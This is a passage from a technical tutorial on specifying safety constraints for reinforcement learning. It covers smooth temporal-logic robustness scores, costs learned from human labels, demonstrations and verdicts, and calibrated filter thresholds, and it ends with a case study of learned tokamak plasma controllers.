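$$\rho=\min_t\,\max\Big\{\frac{d_t}{2}-1,\;\max_{t\le t'\le t+1}\Big(1-\frac{v_{t'}}{0.5}\Big)\Big\},$$

and the safety constraint is $\rho\ge0$. Here are two invented drives, sampled every half second, in which the robot keeps its final speed afterwards:

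| Time | Distance to person | Speed, early braking | Speed, late braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.8 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 1.5 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 2.5 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |

The person is inside the zone at 0.5 s, so the robot has until 1.5 s to slow down. With early braking, the score is $1-0.4/0.5=0.2$. With late braking, the best speed margin by 1.5 s is $1-0.8/0.5=-0.6$, but the distance margin at 0.5 s is $1.8/2-1=-0.1$. The score is the maximum of the two, −0.1.

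The gradient of that score therefore pushes the policy to keep 20 cm further from the person at 0.5 s, and gives it no incentive to brake earlier. Keeping further away satisfies the rule, because the robot only has to slow down when someone is near. If the designer wants the robot to brake reliably, the training scenarios need people who step into the zone whatever the robot does. The policy also needs memory or a timer, because the current distance and speed do not show how long ago someone entered.

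### Smooth scores that are never falsely positive

Pathwise training needs smooth versions of these minima and maxima. A score is *sound* if a positive value always means that the trajectory satisfies the rule. A score that uses LSE for both operations is not sound, because LSE overstates a maximum. Suppose the robot drives at 0.55 m/s for a full second, or 11 samples, so every speed margin is −0.1. With $\kappa=10$, LSE gives $-0.1+(\ln 11)/10=+0.14$, which is positive even though the robot did not slow down.

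Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, solve this by replacing the maximum with a weighted average,

$$\frac{\sum_i a_ie^{\kappa a_i}}{\sum_i e^{\kappa a_i}}.$$

An average never exceeds its largest member. In the example above, the average is exactly −0.1. The minimum still uses the LSE form, $-\tfrac1\kappa\ln\sum_i e^{-\kappa a_i}$, which is never above the true minimum. Both errors lower the score, so a positive score is reliable at any $\kappa$. This argument works only if every "not" applies to a basic condition, because negating a whole smoothed expression would reverse the direction of its error.

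Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, compare all four combinations:

| Minimum | Maximum | Positive score proves compliance | Negative score proves a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSE form | LSE | No | No |
| LSE form | Weighted average | Yes | No |
| Weighted average | LSE | No | Yes |
| Weighted average | Weighted average | No | No |

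The second row suits a safety constraint. The third is useful for *falsification*, in which engineers search for trajectories that break a rule and do not want false alarms.

*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) uses averages throughout. For "always", the score is based on a geometric mean if every margin is positive. Otherwise, it is the average margin over all steps, with positive margins counted as zero. The score always has the correct sign, but it is not smooth at the boundary between compliance and violation, where a constrained policy tends to operate. Averaging also dilutes short violations. One step with a margin of −0.5 in a delivery of 1,000 steps gives a score of −0.0005, which would hardly change a dual variable.

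### The price of soundness

A sound score can reject trajectories that comply with the rule. Suppose a robot keeps a margin of 0.2 for all 1,000 steps. The LSE form of the minimum with $\kappa=20$ is $0.2-\ln 1000/20=-0.15$, so the robot appears to break the rule.

Errors also add up through a nested formula. The slowing rule takes a minimum over 1,000 steps, each with a maximum over 12 values (one distance margin and 11 speed margins). Subtracting LSE's largest error, $\ln m/\kappa$, gives LME, which is a sound maximum. The total error can then reach $(\ln 1000+\ln 12)/\kappa=9.4/\kappa$. With $\kappa=20$ this is 0.47, so the robot might have to slow to 0.27 m/s to be sure of a positive score under a 0.5 m/s limit. With $\kappa=100$ it is 0.09, and slowing to 0.45 m/s is enough, but the gradient changes more abruptly.

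Gilpin and colleagues showed in simulation when a low or a high $\kappa$ is useful. With $\kappa=2$, a robot spent extra time inside each target region, which left more room for disturbances. In a second task, the robot had to pass through a narrow tunnel, and they raised $\kappa$ to 10 because a more conservative score would have ruled out that route. For the warehouse robot, a sound score with a low $\kappa$ could likewise rule out a narrow aisle that is safe to use.

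### Keeping the gradient on the violation

Soundness does not ensure that the gradient reaches the dangerous steps. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot arm that hands parts to a person. The arm must stay out of the person's zone until it has picked up a part, keep at least 10 cm away from the person, and move no faster than 0.25 m/s within 30 cm of them. In the test trajectories, the arm entered the zone for about a third of a second and then waited safely for the rest of the task. The true score was −0.05, while plain LSE gave +0.023 and the sound version gave −0.177.

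As the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the violating steps' share of the gradient fell from 22% to 4% with both versions of LSE. The rest was on safe waiting steps with similar margins.

Their replacement for the maximum chooses non-negative weights $p_i$ that add up to 1:

$$\max_p\Big(\sum_i p_iz_i-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i p_i^2\Big).$$

The solution is $p_i=\max(0,z_i-\theta)/\gamma$, where $\theta$ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. For values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 with $\gamma=0.5$, the threshold is 0.7 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and exactly 0. After a small constant shift, the result is never above the true maximum and at most $\gamma/2$ below it, however many steps there are. The minimum works the same way with the signs reversed. In the arm simulation, the violating steps kept the full weight at every task length.

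Damera and colleagues then used each score to correct the arm's movements at 16 pairs of pick-up and handover positions. For a 40-second task, the new score typically produced a compliant movement after one or two updates, compared with 17 to 20 for the sound LSE. The advantage was smaller when they counted updates until the smoothed constraint held, because the new score is more conservative. At 40 seconds, 3 of 32 runs never met the smoothed constraint. A sharpened version of the averaging approach also produced compliant movements within one or two updates, but left almost no safety margin.

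A drawback of zero weights is that a step just beyond the threshold has no influence until it becomes critical. The experiments optimised individual movements, so they do not show how well the score works for training a policy to handle many situations.

PPO can use the exact minimum and maximum, but a single score for a whole delivery makes its gradient noisy.

### One constraint or several

A designer could join all the robot's rules with "and" and constrain the lowest score. This needs only one dual variable, but the exact minimum gives a gradient only for the rule with the lowest score, so the choice of units determines which violation training corrects first. A smooth minimum spreads the gradient across the rules but adds another approximation error.

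Damera and colleagues keep each top-level rule as a separate constraint with its own multiplier. This avoids the extra error and lets the designer set a different margin for each rule. It also makes conflicts easier to find, because a multiplier that keeps rising while the others settle indicates which rule the robot cannot satisfy.

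## Learned costs for hazards no sensor reads

Every cost so far has been computed from a sensor reading or a simulator output. Suppose the warehouse robot also carries open crates of small parts. A worker can easily see that parts have spilled, or that a heavy crate has crushed the carton under it, but nothing on the robot measures spilling or crushing. A designer can train a neural network to estimate the cost from human judgements: labels on single images, demonstrations by a skilled operator, or verdicts on whole deliveries.

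### Labels on images

The usual method starts with a *world model* trained on recordings of a robot's camera images and actions. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. People then label the recorded images "failed" or "not failed". A third network, the *margin function* $\ell(z)$, is trained on these labels to output a negative number when the latent state $z$ comes from a failed image and a positive number otherwise. This margin replaces clearance. Reinforcement learning inside the world model estimates a reachability value, the lowest future margin under the safest actions, and a filter uses that value to check the robot's actions.

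People give yes-or-no labels because judging how close a crate is to spilling is much harder. But such labels produce a poorly shaped margin. For a safe state $z^+$ and a failed state $z^-$, the usual training loss is

$$\max(0,\,\delta-\ell(z^+))+\max(0,\,\delta+\ell(z^-)).$$

The loss is zero once every safe state scores above $\delta$ and every failed state scores below $-\delta$. It therefore doesn't require a crate that is about to tip to score lower than a level one. The output must also be bounded for the value to be well defined, so it tends to stay near its maximum for almost all safe states and drop steeply at the boundary.

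Suppose $x$ is 1 for a level crate and 0 at the point of spilling, and the trained margin is $\tanh(20x)$. The margin is 1.00 at $x=0.5$ and 0.96 at $x=0.1$. A typical barrier filter accepts an action if the value after it is at least, say, 90% of the value after the safest action. If the safest action keeps $x$ at 0.5, an action that tips the crate to $x=0.1$ passes, because 0.96 is more than 0.90. If the margin were $x$ itself, the same action would score 0.1 against a requirement of 0.45, and the filter would reject it.

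### LatentCBF

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, analysed this problem and proposed a remedy called LatentCBF. They first bounded how steep the value can be. Let $L_\ell$ and $L_V$ be the steepest slopes of the margin and the value, and let $L_f$ be the most by which one time step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. The discounted reachability recursion combines the present margin with the smaller of that margin and the next value, so

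$$L_V\le(1-\gamma)L_\ell+\gamma\max\{L_\ell,\;L_fL_V\}.$$

If $L_\ell$ is the larger term in the bracket, then $L_V\le L_\ell$. Otherwise, solving for $L_V$ gives the second term below:

$$L_V\le L_\ell\,\max\Big\{1,\;\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\},\qquad \gamma L_f<1.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_f=1.005$, the value can be at most about twice as steep as the margin. A gentle margin therefore keeps the value gentle, but this bound doesn't prove that a steep margin makes the value steep. The evidence for that comes from a simulated car, where a classifier margin gave all the sampled actions similarly high values, while a smooth margin rated about half of them as less safe.

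LatentCBF uses the same yes-or-no labels but adds two terms to the loss, both borrowed from a method for training image generators. One widens the gap between the average scores of safe and failed states. The other penalises $(\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert-\beta)^2$ at random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states, which pushes the slope of $\ell$ towards a constant $\beta$. Adding a constant to $\ell$ would change neither term, so LatentCBF keeps the original loss, with $\delta=0$, to keep $\ell$ at zero on the boundary between safe and failed states.

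The researchers also changed the safety critic's training data. These data normally come from the safety policy, which may never pick anything up, but the filter has to evaluate the actions of a policy that does. The researchers therefore took half the data from each policy.

In simulation, a car with a camera had to avoid two round obstacles. Without a filter, 41 of 100 runs had no collisions. A switching filter gives the safety policy full control when the value gets too low, while a barrier filter searches for the smallest sufficient correction.

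| Margin function | Filter | Average size of correction | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Switching | 1.5 | 97% |
| Ordinary classifier | Barrier | 1.3 | 97% |
| With slope penalty | Switching | 2.0 | 100% |
| With slope penalty | Barrier (LatentCBF) | 1.1 | 100% |

The slope penalty cut the largest one-step jump in the margin by 86%. The headline result is that corrections were 45% smaller, at 1.1 compared with 2.0 for a switching filter that uses the same new margin. Compared with the ordinary switching filter, they were 27% smaller.

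The hardware results are stronger. A robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any, using a policy learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Each method had 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, ordinary margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
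| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Most of the gain came from one starting position, where the unfiltered policy always spilled and LatentCBF always succeeded. From another, LatentCBF succeeded in 40% of trials and stalled in the rest. LatentCBF had no spills in sixty trials, but its true spill rate could still be about 5%. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lift, a version of LatentCBF trained without the mixed data spilled in 20% of trials.

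The slope penalty makes the margin easier to use, but it adds no information about the hazard. The designer chooses $\beta$, and the labels still distinguish only failed from not failed. A margin of 0.3 therefore does not correspond to a physical quantity, such as the number of degrees before the crate tips.

### When the image doesn't show the hazard

LatentCBF relies on people being able to recognise a failure from the robot's own observations. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a hazard that a colour camera cannot show. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The failure labels came from an infrared camera. A filter that used only colour images let the wax overheat in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used infrared images always lifted the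 pan in time.

Accuracy alone would have hidden most of this problem. A simple classifier was right 87% of the time on the encoded colour images and 97% of the time on the infrared ones, but one label was much more common than the other, so a high score was easy to get. The researchers estimated that the colour images supplied only 22% of the information needed to determine the label, while the infrared images supplied 80%.

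In a second task, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A model with only colour images could recognise a spill after it happened, but it had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor in the gripper, the model made that mistake only once. Kim and colleagues report that using the extra sensor only during training made the colour-only robot safer, though more cautious. For the warehouse robot, the designer could likewise put scales under the crates during training to record lost parts.

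### Demonstrations

If a shortcut would save time and skilled operators never take it, something probably forbids it. *Inverse constraint learning* uses this idea to infer a constraint from safe demonstrations and a known reward:

1. Train a policy to maximise the reward with no constraint.
2. Train a classifier to separate the states this policy visits from the states the operators visit. Its output becomes the learned cost.
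3. Retrain the policy with a limit on that cost, then update the classifier with the new policy's states, and repeat.

*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) describes an earlier method that needs no trial policies. It searches for constraints under which each demonstration would be locally optimal. If several constraints fit, the method marks a state as safe or unsafe only when all of them classify it the same way, and otherwise returns "unsure". But the designer has to describe the unsafe region with simple shapes, such as boxes.

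*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, the learned cost marks every state from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures themselves, such as contact with a shelf. A successful operator never enters such a state, because no action could then prevent the failure. The demonstrations therefore look the same whether the operator was avoiding only the shelf or every state that leads inevitably to hitting it.

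The classifier cannot tell the two apart either. Its ideal output is

$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{operator}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ measures how often each one visits state $s$. This is infinite wherever the policy goes and the operator never does. The proof assumes that the operator visits every recoverable state at least occasionally. Real operators don't, so a learned constraint can also forbid places that they avoided out of habit.

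Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars driving around a circular obstacle. One could turn and change speed about twice as fast as the other. The method learned from about 200 demonstrations per car. For the agile car, it learned a region that nearly matched the obstacle, and for the sluggish car, a larger one. Both resembled the regions that a reachability solver computed.

The learned constraint therefore depends on the demonstrator's machine. Suppose the demonstrations come from a heavily loaded robot that needs 1.7 m to stop from 2 m/s. A lighter robot that needs only 1.4 m would keep 30 cm more distance than necessary. Moving a constraint from the lighter robot to the heavier one is safe if a new policy learns to satisfy it fully, because the policy must then brake early enough for its own machine. But if the boundary only triggers an emergency stop, the heavier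 robot will start to brake at 1.4 m and hit the person at about 1 m/s. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from machines with different dynamics and keeping only the region that all the constraints forbid, but they did not test this.

The dependence on dynamics can also be useful because it saves a separate reachability calculation. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use a learned constraint to label simulated trajectories, then train a barrier function on them. The loss favors positive values in safe states, negative values in unsafe ones, and a rate of change that satisfies the barrier inequality. In four simulated systems, the learned barrier performed comparably to one trained with true labels. The method assumes a known task controller and treats the expert's departures from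 it as evidence of danger, so if the operator skips an aisle because its floor is noisy, the robot will learn that the aisle is unsafe.

### One verdict for a whole delivery

A reviewer may find it easier to watch a delivery and say "that was unsafe" than to mark the moments that made it so. The training algorithm, however, needs a cost for each step. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, train a network on such verdicts to estimate the probability $P_t$ that the delivery is safe up to step $t$. With $P_{-1}=1$ before the delivery starts, the cost of a step is the fall in the logarithm of that probability:

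$$c_t=\ln P_{t-1}-\ln P_t,\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}c_t=-\ln P_T.$$

If the estimate drops from 0.95 to 0.19 when a crate tips, that step has a cost of $\ln 5=1.61$. A step that leaves the estimate unchanged has zero cost. The network's structure prevents the estimate from rising, so later good behaviour cannot offset the cost of a spill.

The designer can calculate the cost limit from the required safety probability. To require an average safety probability of at least 0.9, Low and Kumar limit the average total cost to $-\ln 0.9=0.105$. This is sufficient because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, but it can be much stricter than intended. If 95 deliveries have an estimated probability of 1 and five have 0.01, the average probability is 0.95, which meets the requirement, but the average cost is 0.23, which exceeds the limit. Training also discounts later costs,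 which removes the guarantee.

They compared their method, TraCeS, with a version of PPO-Lagrangian that was given the true cost and the limit of 25. The rewards below are fractions of that baseline's reward.

| Task | Reward | Cost, TraCeS | Cost, informed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle 1 | 93% | 16.2 | 21.5 |
| Point robot, circle 2 | 99% | 19.8 | 29.1 |
| Car, circle 1 | 95% | 11.3 | 23.5 |
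| Car, circle 2 | 94% | 11.9 | 28.3 |
| Ant | 87% | 19.5 | 14.4 |
| Half-cheetah | 79% | 22.4 | 2.1 |
| Hopper | 154% | 17.1 | 29.1 |
| Walker | 82% | 24.1 | 10.3 |

TraCeS stayed under the limit on all eight tasks and four others. It nearly matched the informed policy's reward on the circle tasks. On three of the four running tasks, it earned less reward and had a higher cost than the informed policy. The informed policy broke the limit on three tasks, so a perfect cost function does not ensure a safe result.

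A simpler version learned a cost for each step and a separate budget, but it often failed, with an average cost of 284 on the hopper. One difficulty is that adding the same amount to the total cost and the budget doesn't change any predicted verdict, so the verdicts cannot determine either number.

The learned cost peaked at about the moment the true violation count reached 25, with smaller spikes at other violations. This matches the verdicts, since the delivery became "unsafe" only at the 25th violation, but it assigns most of the cost to that violation and little to the 24 before it.

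A script produced the verdicts by applying the true limit, so they contained no mistakes. Human reviewers would disagree and overlook things. TraCeS also needed between 2,749 and 5,830 labelled trajectories per task. Watching 5,000 warehouse deliveries of 100 seconds each would take about 139 hours. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) instead infers the constraint from preferences, which may be easier for people to give.

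### Costs written by language models

A language model can turn a written safety rule into code that calculates a cost. The code can use only variables already in the robot's software, so it cannot detect a spill directly, but it might instead penalise sharp turns with a full crate. An engineer can read and correct the code, unlike the weights of a network.

An early example is *E2CFD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model received a description of the task, the safety requirement and the original code, and wrote several candidate costs. People removed unsuitable candidates, and the rest were scored in short training runs. The language model then used a weighted mixture of them to write the next batch. On one navigation task, the share of episodes in which the robot entered a danger zone fell from 22% with plain PPO to between 0% and 3.9%. The danger zones never moved,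 and there were only three training runs per method. The generated cost was added to the reward as a penalty, so the finished policy had no set limit to meet.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses generated costs for a harder problem, learning from recordings that contain no violations. These recordings can include states just before a collision that a person prevented, which an algorithm may treat as safe. The paper's method, PROCO, has a language model write code for a cost that is stricter than the written rule. The code must flag all of up to 100 known unsafe examples and a moderate share of the safe recordings. If it fails, the results are fed back to the language model for another attempt. A learned model of the robot then simulates short continuations of the recordings, and the generated cost labels the dangerous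 ones.

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing algorithms and tested them on 17 simulated tasks:

| Algorithm | Tasks rated safe, without → with PROCO | Average reward, without → with PROCO |
|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

The large gain in safety comes with a large loss of reward, and on several tasks the safest version earned almost none. "Safe" here means an average cost of up to 10, although the stated goal was zero.

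Safety got worse when the researchers left out either the instruction to be stricter or the check against data. But even a finished rule that detected the danger in 100 out of 100 fresh examples could still miss 3% of similar dangers. In this check, the language model could revise its code until it passed on the same 100 examples, so the true miss rate could be higher.

### Learned costs in language-model training

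Language models often learn from human feedback, with a network trained on people's judgements scoring each answer. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which scores helpfulness and harm separately. Training maximises the average learned reward $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, while the average learned cost $c(x,y)$ must stay below a threshold $d$ (*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The problem has the same form as the robot's, so the average cost can stay below the threshold even when a few answers are very harmful. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) gives each kind of harm its own learned cost and threshold, so that a low score on one cannot offset a high score on another. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) also learns its constraints from data, on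 the grounds that harm in language depends too much on context to specify by hand.

### When the gradient leads to the network's mistakes

A neural network has a gradient almost everywhere, but in states unlike any in its training data, the gradient reflects only how the network extrapolates. A policy that follows this gradient may end up in states that the network wrongly rates as safe, and PPO can find the same states by trial and error. The proxy problem applies here too, but a network has many more errors to exploit than a formula such as time-to-collision, and they are harder to predict.

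*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of such an error. The world model's training data never showed a simulated car entering one of two danger zones. For a drive into that zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. Any cost computed from this prediction would make the zone look harmless. The example shows how the error arises, but not how often a trained policy finds one.

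#### Uncertainty estimates

One reply is to treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous. Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure their disagreement, $u$. The safety margin becomes

$$\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor. The margin is negative if the state looks like a failure or if the disagreement exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The measure has to examine the step from one state to the next, because the predicted state may look perfectly ordinary, as it did when the car jumped. They report that the filter reliably prevented failures in three camera-based tasks in simulation and on a real robot arm, one of which was the block-stacking game Jenga.

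Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ using recordings of familiar situations, so that at most a chosen share of such situations triggers an alarm. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar danger, and networks trained on the same recordings can make the same wrong prediction. Disagreement between their motion predictions also gives no warning if the robot moves as predicted but the classifier has learned to identify spills incorrectly.

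*When World Models Lie* (2026) updates its uncertainty estimate from the prediction errors the robot observes while running. Simulated and real robots were safer with this method than with existing ones, but it can respond only after the robot observes errors, and it offers no formal guarantee.

#### Fresh labels

Another option is to keep labelling the policy's behaviour as it changes. Low and Kumar retrained their network on new trajectories throughout training, mixed with old ones so that it did not lose what it had learned. To save effort, they requested labels mainly where the network's estimates were uncertain, and the results were about as good as with labels on every trajectory. This supports selective labelling but does not show how much worse the policy would have been without new labels.

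In the LatentCBF experiment, the arm spilled sweets when the critic had not trained on the task policy's actions, which is more direct evidence that the data must cover the policy's own behaviour. Reviewing only uncertain cases would miss a new way of stacking crates that the network is confidently wrong about, so people still need to review a random sample of deliveries with low predicted costs.

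#### Calibrated thresholds

A designer can also accept that the network makes errors and use *conformal calibration* to set its alarm threshold from known hazards. The network scores $n$ unsafe actions that it did not train on, with higher scores meaning more danger. To miss at most a share $\delta$ of hazards, the designer sets the threshold at the $k$th lowest score, where $k$ is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most $k/(n+1)$. With 598 hazards and $\delta=0.02$, $k$ is 11 and the chance is at most about 1.8%.

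The guarantee holds for any network, however poor, but only on average over all hazards. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) showed how much the miss rate for particular hazards can differ from that average. They calibrated three filters to miss 2% of hazards in a simulation where a ball had to cross a maze in which one block appeared at a random position. Each filter received camera images and the ball's position and speed, and braked the ball if it rejected an action.

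| Source of the filter's latent state | All hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Safe actions rejected | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained partly on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The first encoder discarded the block's position, even though the block was visible in the images. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, its filter never both accepted the safe action and rejected the dangerous one. The filter still met the overall target because it caught almost all wall collisions. With the separate encoder, the agent reached as many goals as it did with no filter, while wall contacts fell from 37% to 6% of episodes and block contacts from 11% to 1%. These results come from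 one maze and one world model.

A designer can check for this problem before building a filter. Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells and measure the fraction of safe actions that share a cell with a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject all of these safe actions to catch every recorded hazard. The fraction was 96–97% for the first encoder and 44–46% for the separate one.

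For the warehouse robot, spills and crushed cartons should have separate thresholds, so that good detection of one cannot offset poor detection of the other. A 2% target needs at least 49 examples of each. With exactly 49, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so one unusually low score could make the robot reject most safe actions.

Optimisation also undermines the assumption behind the guarantee. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, but a trained policy may favour actions that the network wrongly scores as safe. *When World Models Lie* adds that a filter's recovery manoeuvres can break the assumption if the calibration data contain none. After each round of training, the designer therefore has to collect new hazards in simulation, with the new policy driving and the filter on, and set the thresholds again.

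## One specification worked from hazard to deployment

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, for research into fusion power. If the control system loses control of the plasma, the plasma can collapse in a disruption, which can damage the machine. In 2022, researchers reported running a learned controller on TCV, a tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center. They had to make many of the same choices as the warehouse robot's designer, and later teams changed several of those choices.

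### The TCV controller

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in simulation to set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The network received 92 measurements: 34 from loops that sense magnetic flux, 38 from magnetic field probes, 19 coil currents, and the difference between two of those currents.

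The researchers mostly wanted to control different quantities. They specified the plasma's current, position and outline, and the location of its X-points, where the magnetic field in the cross-section falls to zero. *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Felici, 2022) also lists coil quantities, including currents and a penalty for voltages outside their limits. No sensor on TCV measures the plasma's outline directly. The simulator had the exact outline, so the software could score it during training. On the real machine, the controller used only the raw measurements and the target values, and the researchers reconstructed the outline after each experiment, or "shot".

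The software converted each error into a score between 0 and 1, so that kiloamperes and centimetres became comparable. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give the curve that they used for this, where $e$ is the error:

$$\text{score}(e)=\min\Big(1,\;\frac{2}{1+19^{(e-g)/(b-g)}}\Big).$$

The designer chooses a good error $g$, which scores 1, and a bad error $b$, which scores 0.1. The original settings for the plasma's outline were $g = 0.5$ cm and $b = 5$ cm, which give an error of 2 cm a score of 0.55.

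A weighted formula then combined the scores $x_i$ into one reward:

$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_ix_ie^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_ie^{\alpha x_i}},$$

where $w_i$ is the importance of each score. A negative $\alpha$ puts most of the weight on the worst score. With equal importance and $\alpha=-5$, a coil-current score of 0.9 and a shape score of 0.3 combine to 0.33, compared with a plain average of 0.60. The original controllers used this formula or a geometric mean.

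With this formula, lowering one score can raise the combined score. If the coil-current score drops from 0.9 to 0.55 and the shape score stays the same, the combined score rises from 0.33 to 0.36, because the coil-current score, still the better of the two, now gets more weight. Lowering a score has this effect whenever it is more than $1/|\alpha|$ above the combined score. Training can therefore increase the combined score slightly by giving up spare safety margin. The log-sum-exp form of the minimum doesn't have this problem, because raising any score always raises the result.

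Breaking certain limits ended the simulated episode and gave a large negative reward. These included limits on coil current and on the edge safety factor, which measures how the magnetic field winds around the outside of the plasma. Felici also gives the examples of a plasma too far from its target and a simulator that fails to find a solution. The software checked these conditions at all five simulator steps within each control step, so it could catch a brief violation between two decisions. But the method had no cost limit or dual variable, so an operator could not tell from it how often the controller was allowed to break a limit.

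On the real machine, the controller took over from a conventional one after the plasma had formed. In the main demonstration it changed the plasma's current, height and shape in turn, with average errors of 0.62 kA in current and 0.75 cm in outline, within the targets of 5 kA and 2 cm. The reconstruction is typically accurate to about 1 cm, so the true error in the outline could have been larger than reported. Other shots produced more difficult shapes, including two separate plasmas held in the vessel for 0.2 seconds.

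The specification had taken several attempts. Tracey (2023), in *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the team had to revise the reward before the plasma was stable. A power supply could also stick at zero when its current changed direction, so the team added a term that discouraged currents near zero. The controller then learned to apply more voltage when the current crossed zero. Degrave and colleagues did not claim that the controller would always avoid disruptions, and they recommended a separate protection system for any tokamak that cannot tolerate them.

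### What later tokamak controllers changed

Tracey and colleagues tested a stricter curve for the outline, with a good error of 0 and a bad error of 2.5 cm:

| Error | Score on the original curve | Score on the stricter curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 cm | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

The stricter curve still rewards improvement when the error is below half a centimetre, but gives almost no guidance when it is 10 cm. On a task that began at the target shape, it cut the average simulated error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm over five training runs. The researchers then applied the same settings to X-points in a harder task, where the controller had to bring two of them close together. Training with the stricter curve from the start usually failed, but training first with the original curve and then with the stricter one cut the X-point error by 57%.

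The results on TCV were less favourable. For the simple task, the policy trained with the stricter curve had about half the error of the updated baseline in simulation (0.18 cm against 0.35 cm) but a larger error on the machine (0.86 cm against 0.70 cm). With one shot each, this difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support choosing the stricter curve. For the harder task, the X-point error on the machine was about half that of an earlier shot, but the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the controller took over. The error covers only the period before the disruption, so on its own it would make the shot look successful.

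Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) reported a learned controller on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Like the TCV controller, it works directly from magnetic measurements, so it can replace DIII-D's usual method of reconstructing the plasma's shape in real time and calculating the errors from it. Its reward has three parts, which measure the outline's average distance from its target, the error in the plasma's centre and the error in its X-point. Each part scores 0.1 at an error of 8 cm, and training episodes ended when the error exceeded 16 cm.

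The first controllers had trained mostly on plasmas that cooled during the episode. In one shot with stronger heating, the plasma's centre stayed in place but its outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The reward had no separate term for distance to the wall, and averaging the error over the outline understates a local bulge. If an eighth of the outline is 8 cm out of place and the rest is perfect, the average error is 1 cm and the score is 0.82. New controllers, trained with temperatures and densities held constant within each episode, performed better when heating changed. Over 11 shots, one of them kept the average outline error mostly below 1.2 cm, though its vertical X-point error was typically about 4 cm.

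Skipping reconstruction saves computation but leaves a runtime monitor with no shape estimate to check. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, added an output that estimates the shape error from the same measurements. A monitor could use this estimate, but it would rely on the controller's sensors and most of its network, so one fault could make both wrong. They also hid a random 30% of the magnetic sensors in each training episode so that one policy could handle many combinations of broken sensors. The warehouse robot's designer can likewise hide parts of the laser scan during training.

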